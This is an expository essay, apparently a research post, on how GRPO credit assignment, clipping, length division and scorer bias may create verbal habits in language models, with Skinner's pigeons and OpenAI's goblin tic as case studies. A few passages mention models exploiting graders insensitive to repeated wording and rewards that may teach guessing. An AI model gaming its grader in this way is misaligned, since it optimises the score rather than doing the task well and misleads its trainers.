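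The most direct evidence for hidden token-level credit comes from a stricter test by Cheng and colleagues, who checked whether the tokens that became more likely were the ones that deserved credit. For each token in a sample, they generated 256 continuations from just after it and 256 from just before it. They then adjusted for how often the model would have chosen the token anyway, so that they could compare writing that token with writing something else. Tokens that the update had boosted were worth more on average than tokens it had suppressed, in both correct and wrong responses.

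The differences are tiny, however. Cheng and colleagues plot them in thousandths of a point, while the estimate for any one token has a standard error of about 0.04 if the model succeeds half the time. The effect is therefore visible only across many tokens, and many worthless tokens must still rise in any one update. The gap widened as the batch grew from 16 to 96 and as the number of responses per prompt rose from one to eight, as one would expect if cancellation needs a good mix of responses. The gap shrank or even reversed when nearly all responses in a group succeeded or nearly all failed.

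### Is the cancellation good for training?

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DaGRPO* that these opposing pushes harm training. When a correct and a wrong response share a reasoning template, the correct one reinforces it and the wrong one suppresses it. The researchers argue that this makes training unstable, and that the model loses the learning signal for valid patterns and may even "unlearn" them. Their method drops responses when GPT-4o rates the correct and wrong ones as too similar in quality, and adds worked solutions from a stronger model. It raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 4.7 percentage points over GRPO, though the added solutions could account for some of that.

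A push of zero leaves a token's probability unchanged, and a model that already writes grammatical sentences doesn't need more reward for grammar, so the worry about unlearning seems overstated. Instability is a more serious concern, but it arises mainly when opposing pushes come in separate updates and move the model first one way and then the other. This is a reason to keep successes and failures in the same update.

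Cheng and colleagues tried this. Their training software collected eight responses to each of 128 prompts and then split them into four smaller batches, with an update after each. By default, the split could scatter the responses to one prompt across different updates. Their first change kept all the responses to a prompt in the same update. Their second delayed updates until there were enough correct and wrong responses for a balanced batch. The average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent, was:

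| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Prompts kept together | Balanced batches | Both changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

In the opposite experiment, they put correct and wrong responses into separate updates, and performance dropped substantially. Together, these results are good evidence that opposing pushes help when they occur in the same update, but the size of the benefit is less certain. The largest gain, 7.2 points, was for a model whose ordinary training run collapsed, so much of it may come from avoiding the collapse. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points, and its scores fell on two of the six benchmarks. Balancing the batches also discards some responses, which changes the training data as well as how the pushes cancel.

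Cheng and colleagues tested the batching changes only on mathematics problems scored as right or wrong, and left other domains to future work. Their reward had no component for format or length, so it did not favour particular phrases. A reward model that grades chat responses may well favour some phrases, and the push on those phrases would then not average to zero, however well the batches were mixed.

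## Where the cancellation breaks down

A phrase can become more common even when it doesn't affect the score. Sometimes this happens by chance, because random changes to its probability rarely add up to exactly zero, even if they average zero. In other cases, a feature of the training method pushes the probability in the same direction update after update. Because random changes partly cancel, even a small consistent push can have a larger effect than chance over a long training run.

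### Chance

If a model writes eight responses, four correct and four wrong, and each has a 50% chance of including a certain phrase whether or not the answer is right, then each response pushes the phrase's log-odds by +0.5 or −0.5. The pushes cancel in only 70 of the 256 equally likely patterns of use (27%). The total push has a standard deviation of √(8 × 0.25) = √2, or about 1.4.

Averaging over groups shrinks the error. Over n groups, the average push has a standard deviation of √(2/n), which is 0.125 for a batch of 128 prompts. But training adds its updates together, and the total keeps growing, though only with the square root of n. Here is how it compares with a consistent push of 0.1 per group, assuming that the phrase's probability stays near one half:

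| Groups | Typical total from chance | Total from a consistent push of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which keeps the spread at √2 for any mix of right and wrong answers, but the pushes are less equal in size when successes are rare. If only one of the eight responses is correct, its positive credit is as large as the negative credit of the other seven combined. The pushes on a phrase then cancel only if all eight responses contain it or none does, which is 2 patterns out of 256. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a lone success among 16 responses gets 3.87 times the credit of a success in a balanced group, even if it was a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question. They worry that this teaches guessing, but wrong guesses get negative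 credit, so I expect lucky guesses mostly to add noise.

The random walk slows down as the phrase's probability approaches 0 or 1. At 99%, all eight responses contain the phrase in 92% of groups, and these groups give it no net push. The standard deviation of a group's push is √(8p(1 − p)), which falls from 1.4 at 50% to 0.28 at 99%. A small push on the log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times the push, so the same push also moves the probability less near 0 or 1. Together, these two effects make a typical step in probability about 127 times smaller at 99% than at 50%. If chance carries a phrase that far, it may stay there for a long time.

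Chance tends to push an even mix of responses with and without the phrase towards one or the other, though it favours neither. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed a choice between two options under random rewards. On average, the updates make the choice more predictable when either option's probability is between 17.6% and 82.4%, and less predictable outside that range.

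Random rewards are a good test of how far chance can move a real model, because no token affects the reward. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used coin-flip rewards to train partly finished versions of OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. One version started at 13.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems. Four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, which raised the average gain across all eight to 26.8 points. Across the twelve versions from the same late stage of the model's original training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Such large differences between runs suggest that chance matters a lot, although bias in the training algorithm may also have contributed.

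### Unlikely tokens in successful responses

The cancellation can break down for rare tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1% and makes no difference to the score. If it appears in a correct response with a credit of +1, it is pushed up by 0.999. Each correct response without it pushes it down by only 0.001. Its probability may therefore stay inflated until the model happens to write it in a failed response.

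*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "positive-credit contamination". In one example, a response to a geometry problem began with broken formulas, fragments of Korean, the word "Daisy" and "You're absolutely right", then restated the problem and solved it. It was the only correct response in its group of eight, so every token in it got a credit of 2.65.

Their remedy, TACO, reduces positive credit for tokens that are surprising given how certain the model was. It flags a token if

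$$p < \alpha\, e^{-H}$$

where p is the token's probability, H is the entropy of the model's prediction (a measure of how spread out it is) and α is 0.01. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, TACO flags anything below 1%. When the model is evenly divided among 20 tokens, the threshold drops to 0.05%, because an unlikely token is then less likely to be a mistake. A token at a tenth of the threshold keeps 19% of its positive credit, and no token keeps less than 10%. Negative credit stays the same.

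On four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, TACO raised average accuracy across eight mathematics and science benchmarks by 2.2 to 3.2 points over GRPO. Reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens at the same rate did not help. In a test on the smallest model, this method scored 27.0%, compared with 31.7% for TACO. When Lou and colleagues trained for twice as long, GRPO's accuracy on a competition benchmark levelled off and then fell, while TACO's kept rising.

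The evidence that GRPO makes such errors more common is weaker. Lou and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark errors in rewarded responses during the first 50 updates, and it found between 1,942 and 3,119 bad tokens at each checkpoint. This shows that the errors persist, but it doesn't show that credit makes them more common. On average, credit still leaves the probability of a harmless stray token unchanged and lowers the probability of a harmful one.

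TACO may instead help because it shrinks only the positive credit of rare tokens, which adds a consistent push against them. If TACO keeps 19% of a harmless stray token's positive credit, and the token gets +1 and −1 equally often, its credit would average about −0.4. This push is useful if most such tokens are junk, but it does nothing about stock phrases. A closing that the model writes half the time is far above the threshold, so it keeps all its credit.

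### Clipping and reused samples

Training software often samples a large batch of responses and makes several updates from it. After the first update, the model's probabilities differ from those that produced the samples. The algorithm corrects for this with the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and clips the result. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with positive credit stops contributing to the update once its probability exceeds 1.2 times the old value, and a token with negative credit stops once its probability falls below 0.8 times the old value.

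When credit is random, positive and negative updates to a token's probability balance as long as the ratio stays within the clipping limits. Above the upper limit, only the negative updates remain, so they lower the probability. Below the lower limit, only the positive updates remain, so they raise it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a token that starts at 50% with one that starts at 85%. The first has limits of 40% and 60%, so clipping can bring it back from either side. The second has limits of 68% and 102%. Its probability can't reach 102%, so clipping never lowers it, but does raise it when it falls below 68%. This asymmetry affects every token that starts above 83%, and it consistently favours what the model already does.

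In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed clipping as the explanation for why random rewards improved a model's math performance. Before their training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised this by 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding responses at random raised it by 21.4.

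The model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no way to run it. As accuracy rose under random rewards, the share of responses with code also rose, from 65% to as much as 95.6%. This model's responses with code were more often correct, and the code was at least partly the cause, since making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random rewards also failed to help the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested, and made some of them worse.

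The model's use of code grew although the reward did not favour it. To test whether clipping explained this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and none of these runs reproduced the growth over 650 steps. But when they repeated training without clipping from different random seeds, some runs improved a lot and others got worse. They left the exact mechanism open in 2025, while the abstract of the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping bias as the explanation.

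Wu and colleagues challenge this explanation, arguing that the accuracy gains came from data contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's original training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released later, the Qwen model's rate was 0%. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

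Contamination could explain why relying on old habits led to correct answers, but not why training strengthened those habits. Wu and colleagues also use clipping to explain the strengthening. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that a model can be strong at a task without having seen the test, and that this strength matters too. Mao and colleagues likewise found gains on synthetic problems, and memorised answers can't easily explain those gains.

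Chen and colleagues dispute the role of clipping. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, and some with clipping got worse. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model also gained from random rewards without clipping. It went from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable.

They also calculate that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio does not settle the question, because the ordinary update averages zero under random rewards, and a consistent push one-seventeenth as large could overtake it after about 17² ≈ 290 updates. The successful runs without clipping are stronger evidence, because they show that accuracy can rise without it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, leaves the question open because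 the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

Studies agree more closely that clipping makes a model more predictable. Chen and colleagues found that under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the fall to the upper limit. That limit lets a token with a probability of 60% gain 12 percentage points before clipping stops the reward from raising it further, but a token at 1% can gain only 0.2 points. The effect also appears with real rewards. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), entropy fell constantly when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on programming problems with both limits at 0.2. Raising the upper limit made entropy rise and greatly improved test accuracy.

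Clipping could therefore turn a phrase that a model usually writes into one it almost always writes, but it is less likely to make a rare phrase common.

### Dividing by length

The original GRPO divides each response's credit by its length, so a correct response with a credit of +1 gives each token 0.01 if it has 100 tokens and 0.001 if it has 1,000. A wrong response with a credit of −1 gives each token −0.01 or −0.001 at the same lengths.

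The bias arises only when the choice of token changes the length of the response. Otherwise, this weighting doesn't favour phrases that appear in short correct answers, because short answers without the phrase also get ten times the weight and the two still cancel.

Suppose the model can't solve a problem. It can give up after 100 tokens, or hedge and try again until it reaches 1,000. Both responses fail, but each token gets −0.01 in the short response and only −0.001 in the long one, so the update consistently favours the long one. If the model would succeed either way, the signs are reversed and the update consistently favours the short response.

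Length division has little effect on a short closing phrase. Adding five tokens to a 100-token response changes the credit per token from 0.0100 to 0.0095. The phrase gains slightly in wrong answers and loses slightly in correct ones, and the two roughly cancel if the answers are about equally long. Length division is therefore a poor explanation for "I hope this helps", but a more plausible one for long, hesitant passages in answers that turn out wrong.

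Several newer algorithms change the calculation. Dr. GRPO, by Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025), replaces the response's length with a constant and also drops the division by the group's standard deviation. DAPO, by Qiying Yu and colleagues (2025), divides by the total number of tokens across responses. GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, mainly addresses clipping: it uses one probability ratio for the whole response, so that all its tokens stay in the update or drop out together. It still gives each token less weight in a longer response. For a group of just two responses with a credit of +1 each, to keep the arithmetic simple, the weights are:

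| Method | Each token of a 100-token response | Each token of a 1,000-token response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Dr. GRPO, with a constant of 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| DAPO | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| GSPO | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Equal weights do not necessarily raise accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with several of these methods, its average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 34.24% with GRPO, 34.23% with Dr. GRPO and 36.27% with DAPO. DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit and skips prompts on which all responses succeed or all fail, so its lead may be unrelated to length.

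### Common wordings of a useful step

The cancellation argument applies when the choice of token doesn't affect the score. A harder case is a choice among three wordings, two equally good and one worse.

Suppose a model begins the next step with "So" 60% of the time and "Thus" 20% of the time, and both always lead to the correct answer. The other 20% of the time it guesses and fails. The expected score is 0.8, so both words have an advantage of 0.2. The average push on a token's raw score is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.12 for "So" and 0.04 for "Thus". On average, training therefore makes "So" more likely relative to "Thus", even though both always lead to the correct answer.

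If training follows these average pushes exactly and adjusts the three raw scores directly, the probabilities change like this:

| Stage | "So" | "Thus" | Guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Later | 90% | 9% | 1% |

The ratio of "So" to "Thus" has risen from 3:1 to more than 10:1. This push toward "So" is consistent and occurs even without clipping, length division or sampling noise. It weakens as the bad option disappears, because less is left to gain.

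*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026) describes a related effect for whole solutions. A form of solution that appears in several correct responses gets credit in proportion to how often it appears. Like the simple tally for the sign-off, this leaves out the responses that do something else, so it doesn't prove that the common form will become more likely. But the calculation above shows that the common form does become more likely relative to equally good rare ones when the alternatives include failures.

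Cao and colleagues grouped similar solutions using 27 kinds of textual cue, such as "substitute" or "Case 1", then reduced the credit for common kinds of solution and increased it for rare ones. This made the model more likely to solve competition problems when given repeated attempts, most reliably when it had many. The result is consistent with ordinary GRPO crowding out useful alternatives. They grouped solutions by method rather than phrasing, but the same arithmetic applies to phrasing.

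### Side effects through shared weights

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the gradient overlap that Cheng and colleagues describe can also link choices in unrelated texts. A token that makes no difference to the score has no such side effect on average, but a useful token has positive average credit, so it can consistently raise the probability of any phrase whose gradient overlaps with its own.

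For example, training on mathematics might reinforce "Let me check that" because real checks follow it. The same weights might also make the phrase more likely in an email, where nothing needs checking, even if no emails were rewarded in training.

Mao and colleagues provide indirect evidence of such side effects. They replaced the questions in mathematics prompts with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve the problem, and rewarded responses by coin flip. Accuracy on real arithmetic problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Training on nonsense questions therefore changed the answers to real ones only when both kinds of prompt included an instruction to do mathematics.

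The size of the side effect also depends on the model. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo 2 on the same responses with the same random rewards. With one set of responses, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. Neither experiment tests whether reinforcing a useful choice spreads a particular phrase, and with random rewards the direction of change is largely due to chance.

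If a phrase lowers the score in its new setting, training there will push its frequency back down. If the scorer ignores the phrase, its own credit averages zero, and the reward doesn't return it to its earlier frequency. Only a penalty for drifting from the starting model would do that, if training includes one.

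## The argument from shared credit to stock phrases

We can now set out the suspicion about stock phrases as an argument:

1. Training reinforces every token of a rewarded response.
2. Stock phrases occur in rewarded responses without raising the score.
3. Opposing updates do not fully cancel that reinforcement.
4. Nothing in the reward makes the phrase costly.
5. So the phrase becomes a habit.

Versions of this argument are common. According to *Credit Assignment*, a short online explainer, a single score for a whole episode leads to diffuse changes, and this "smearing" is a big source of reinforcement learning's strange side effects. Oks (2026) argues in *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird* that adaptive learning always brings strange tics.

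### Testing the premises

Every token of an above-average response gets positive credit, but a token with positive credit can still become less likely, as often happened in the updates that Cheng and colleagues tracked. Training therefore reinforces every token of such a response only in the sense of giving it positive credit, which doesn't imply that a stock phrase in the response becomes more common.

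When a reward model scores whole chat responses, it is easy to guess that a phrase raises the score but hard to show it. That premise needs a separate test for each phrase and each scorer.

A simpler learner can favor or suppress tokens because of what they appear with. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) adapts a model by adding a fixed number to each token's raw score, using a reward for accuracy. The method suppressed fragments such as "reet", from "street", because the words containing them correlated with lower-quality continuations. But it uses the same number for a token in every context, while a language model can learn to avoid "street" in one context without avoiding "reet" everywhere.

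The argument depends mostly on the claim that opposing updates don't fully cancel. For a token that doesn't affect the score, they do cancel on average. A defender of the argument can point to exceptions: chance movements add up, clipping favours phrases the model already tends to use, common wordings of a useful step gain more probability than rare ones, and shared weights spread phrases to new settings.

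This reply works, but it changes the argument, because shared credit now needs another cause to produce a habit. Which phrases we should expect depends on that cause. Chance could favour almost any phrase that the model already writes fairly often. Clipping could favour mainly the very common phrases, and shared weights could favour only phrases that resemble something useful.

A stock phrase may also lower the reward, since some developers penalise length and a good grader might mark down boilerplate. However, a five-word closing adds very little length, and according to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models can exploit graders that are insensitive to repeated wording. The more serious problem is that the lack of a penalty doesn't make a phrase more common. It only allows a phrase that became common for some other reason to stay common.

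Even if all four premises hold, they explain only why a model might acquire some habit, not which one. If separately trained models share a phrase, chance is a poor explanation, because independent random changes would rarely produce the same phrase. The models may have learned from similar text, so that clipping entrenched phrases that were already common in all of them. In that case, the text explains which phrase they share, and shared credit explains only why it became more frequent.

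### Skinner's pigeons

In 1948, the psychologist B. F. Skinner published *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, the classic study of accidental reinforcement. He kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put them in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock presented food for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One turned anticlockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it.

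Skinner proposed that a bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived. It is then more likely to be doing the same thing at the next feeding, which strengthens the habit further. He also recognised that each repetition without food weakens the habit, which can cancel the effect of an occasional reward. That was one reason feeding every 15 seconds worked much better than feeding every minute.

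One bird learned to hop from side to side, and hopped more than 10,000 times after the feeding stopped before it nearly quit. Skinner later extinguished the hop again and restarted the timed feeding. This time the bird began walking around the cage, and the hop never came back. We would expect a different habit the second time if the bird acquired its habits by accident, but this was only one bird.

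In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure with six new pigeons and recorded what the birds did during each second between feedings. Four of the pigeons received food regardless of their behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds. All four ended up pecking at the wall around the feeder just before the food came.

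The way this habit developed is hard to reconcile with Skinner's explanation. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the feeder opening than doing anything else, and they were also most often doing this when food arrived. Accidental reinforcement should have strengthened this behavior, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. In one bird, the change happened between the seventh and eighth sessions, with no earlier pecking to reinforce.

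Behaviour soon after a feeding, such as circling or flapping, varied more from bird to bird. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that Skinner had sometimes been describing this behaviour, which can be more striking than the pecking. But these activities rarely coincided with food, so accidental reward doesn't explain them well either.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, fed four more birds on Skinner's timing. All four quickly behaved in almost the same way, bobbing their heads and stepping along the wall that held the feeder. None pecked the wall. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular feeding brings out parts of a pigeon's natural search for food. They also trained two birds to peck and two to turn in circles before giving them food regardless of what they did. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research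 on response‐independent schedules*, report that these birds tended to show similar wall-directed behaviour anyway.

Ingvarsson and Fernandez reviewed the later research and found little evidence for accidental reinforcement. Pigeons that have learned to peck a key for food usually peck much less once food arrives whether or not they peck. Chickens fed on a timer scratch and peck at the floor, as their wild relatives do when foraging. In an experiment with 20 students, only three developed consistent superstitious behaviour.

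Skinner stood by the original result, writing in *Upon Further Reflection* that he had repeated the experiment many times and seen rituals of unpredictable form. The original report gives too little detail to settle the matter. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that it omits the number of sessions and the method of identifying responses. The later experiments measured behaviour much more carefully, and they make accident an unlikely explanation for most of what the pigeons did.

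### From pigeons to language models

Staddon and Zhang (1989), in *Response Selection in Operant Learning*, treated the pigeons' behaviour as a credit assignment problem and cited Minsky's paper. In their simulation, each activity has a strength that fades over time and fluctuates at random, and the strongest activity occurs. A reward increases every strength in proportion to its current value, so the current activity gains most. With four identical activities and a reward at every step, one activity would dominate for roughly 100 to 1,000 steps before another took over. When rewards came only half the time, these spells were much shorter. Free rewards made activities last longer but didn't permanently favour any of them.

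A language model's habits could last longer than those in the simulation, because random changes in a phrase's probability slow down as it nears 100%. But a model trained with GRPO would learn nothing on Skinner's schedule, because GRPO gives every response zero credit when all the rewards are equal.

Random rewards are a closer equivalent, since they differ between responses but don't depend on what the responses contain. When Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model at random, it wrote more Python code, which most of its answers already included. This looks more like the later pigeon experiments than like Skinner's account, because rewards unrelated to behaviour brought out something the learner was already inclined to do. The causes may still differ, since one proposed cause of the model's behaviour is the clipping in GRPO, which has no obvious counterpart in a pigeon.

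The pigeons therefore provide little support for the argument about stock phrases, but they don't refute it, and they suggest a good test. Skinner's explanation predicts that different birds will develop different habits, and later researchers doubted it largely because the birds behaved alike. Researchers can run this test more cleanly with language models by starting every training run from an identical copy of the model.

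### Rival explanations

One alternative explanation is that the scorer rewards the phrase itself. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins partly to a reward of this kind. The goblins, which Oks opens with as an example of a strange tic, are better evidence of scorer bias than of credit reaching irrelevant words.

Even a very small scorer preference can matter. Suppose four responses in a group of eight score 1 and four score 0, and the scorer adds 0.1 to any response with a certain phrase. If the model uses the phrase half the time, this bonus raises the phrase's log-odds by about 0.35 per group on average. After about 16 groups, a fraction of one ordinary training batch, these increases add up to more than the typical total change from chance.

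The phrase may instead come from training examples that people wrote, in which case the model would use it before reinforcement learning began. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) considers both explanations for a figure of speech in which a writer corrects a statement to make it stronger, as in "This is useful, no, essential." The figure is common in advertising copy and motivational posts, which models learn from, and human raters tend to prefer answers that sound confident. The paper says the raters' preference is probably decisive, but acknowledges that nobody has measured the effect of the training text.

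The developer may also have wanted the phrase. A company might want disclaimers on medical questions and train the model to give them through examples, the scorer or both. Sometimes a developer wants a general style and gets a specific habit along with it. In its instructions for the personality behind the goblins, OpenAI called for playful language but did not mention goblins.

Finally, the phrase may affect the rest of the response. "Let me check that" deserves its credit if it makes a real check more likely. This is a good explanation for some phrases that open a line of reasoning, but it can't explain a sign-off, which comes after everything else.

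These explanations can all be true. Examples may introduce a phrase, a scorer may then reward it, and developers may reuse the model's responses as new examples. It is therefore useful to ask how much each cause contributes to a particular phrase.

### What each explanation predicts

Four experiments would help to separate the explanations. The first removes the phrase from each response before scoring but leaves it in the text used for the update, so its tokens still get the response's credit. The others repeat training with new random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices), assign finer credit while keeping the same scorer, and replace the scorer. The table shows what should happen to the phrase during reinforcement learning:

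| Explanation | Phrase removed before scoring | New random seeds | Finer credit, same scorer | New scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared credit plus chance | Still drifts up or down | Rises in some runs, falls in others | Drifts much less | Still drifts |
| Shared credit plus clipping | Still grows if already common | Grows in most runs | Grows much less | Still grows if already common |
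| The scorer rewards it | Stops growing | Grows in most runs | Still grows, perhaps faster | Stops growing, unless the new scorer also likes it |
| People wrote it into the examples | Stays about as common | Common from the start in every run | Stays about as common | Stays, unless the new scorer penalises it |
| The developer wanted it | Stops growing if the scorer taught it, stays if examples did | Appears in every run | Stays or grows | Stops growing if only the old scorer taught it |
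| It steers the response | Still grows | Grows in most runs | Still grows, perhaps faster | Grows if what it leads to still scores well |

Removing the phrase before scoring is the most direct test of scorer bias. It works best when the phrase is a separate sentence at the end of the response, because cutting a hedge out of the middle can change the meaning of what remains. The model might also switch to a paraphrase that the filter misses. If the phrase stops becoming more common, it won't necessarily become rarer, because removing the reward for it doesn't penalize it.

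This test can't distinguish shared credit from steering, because a phrase that leads to better text would keep growing in both cases. Finer credit can, because it should remove credit from a phrase that has no effect and leave it with a useful one. But the finer credit has to be accurate, and even perfect credit would not remove every unnecessary habit. For example, "So" would still outgrow "Thus", because both words had contributed to the reward.

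Repeating the training with new seeds is the best test for chance, provided that the starting model, prompts and scorer stay the same. If the same phrase becomes more common in every run, chance is unlikely to be the main cause, but clipping, scorer bias and steering remain possible. Researchers should also count the phrase before reinforcement learning begins. If it is already as common then as it is afterward, earlier training explains it.

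Replacing the scorer is harder to interpret, because a new scorer also changes which responses succeed and may have learned the same preferences as the old one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* compares two ways of training the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's score for repeated word sequences rose from 11.51 to 13.58 with the first method and fell to 7.52 with the second. The reward may matter for repetition, but the second method also changed the order of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scorer's effect.

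The same difficulty affects repairs to finished products. OpenAI both removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data in one repair, so a drop in mentions of goblins could not show how much each change contributed.

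## Evidence from favourite words and phrases

"Goblin" is the best-documented case of a word spreading through a company's models, because OpenAI could search its own training records. Outside researchers mostly have to compare finished models, count words and ask people which texts they prefer.

### How the goblins spread

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal habits and included the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check because a safety researcher had run into both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

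Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. But the word had also grown more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected its training. Within each reinforcement learning task, it compared the model's responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors with creatures.

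This is good evidence of scorer bias, but it doesn't quite show that the scorer rewarded the word itself. Comparing responses to the same task rules out differences between tasks, but a response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. A plain comparison of averages was misleading for the film reviews with typing errors for the same reason. A better test would replace each goblin with another playful image, leave the rest of the response unchanged, and score both versions.

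The result would help show whether "goblin" earned its credit. If the reward favoured creatures as such, the word did earn it, and finer-grained credit would have reinforced it more precisely. If the reward favoured any playful metaphor, "goblin" earned credit compared with a plain sentence but not compared with another metaphor, such as a wizard. It could then have crowded out other metaphors because the model already used it more often, just as "So" outgrew "Thus". The credit was unearned only if the reward came entirely from playfulness elsewhere in the response, and in that case it should have cancelled out on average. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, which a reward for creatures explains more easily than chance does.

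The scorer alone can't explain why goblins also turned up without the Nerdy personality, because OpenAI applied that reward only when the personality was switched on. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Multiplying a rare word's probability by some factor adds about the same amount to its log-odds whatever the starting probability. We would therefore expect similar proportional rises if training pushed the word up about equally in both settings, through shared weights.

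Reusing the model's outputs probably made the habit worse. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins among the responses that it had GPT-5.5 imitate. A model that imitates a fair sample of its own responses to the same prompts should not change on average, because every response gets the same credit and the effects cancel. But the word becomes more common if the developer's selection favours responses that contain it, or if the examples come from a model or setting that uses it more. Both are plausible here, because one of the rewards gave higher scores to responses that mentioned creatures, and the Nerdy personality mentioned them so often.

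OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that setting. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex, its coding tool, not to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

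The exception for relevance is needed because using a word often isn't always a bad habit. Most of the mentions of frogs that OpenAI found in its data were legitimate. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need".

Habits can also spread between prompts without reinforcement learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to imitate answers that all contained the word "Goblin". Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's question, and the researchers then counted how often goblins appeared under the others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". It tended to spread less when the training prompt moved the model's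 internal state further from its default. Across goblins and three other behaviours, the correlation between this distance and how confined the behaviour was to its training prompt was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Since imitation is enough for a habit to spread, we can learn little about how the word was first rewarded from the fact that goblins reached ordinary chats.

### Why "delve"?

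Years before the goblins, people noticed that ChatGPT overused "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) tried to identify such words systematically and explain them. From 26.7 million biomedical abstracts, they picked 50 words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason (unlike "omicron"). They also had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new ones from the summaries. It used 21 of the 50 words significantly more than the human authors had, including "delves", "underscores" and "surpasses".

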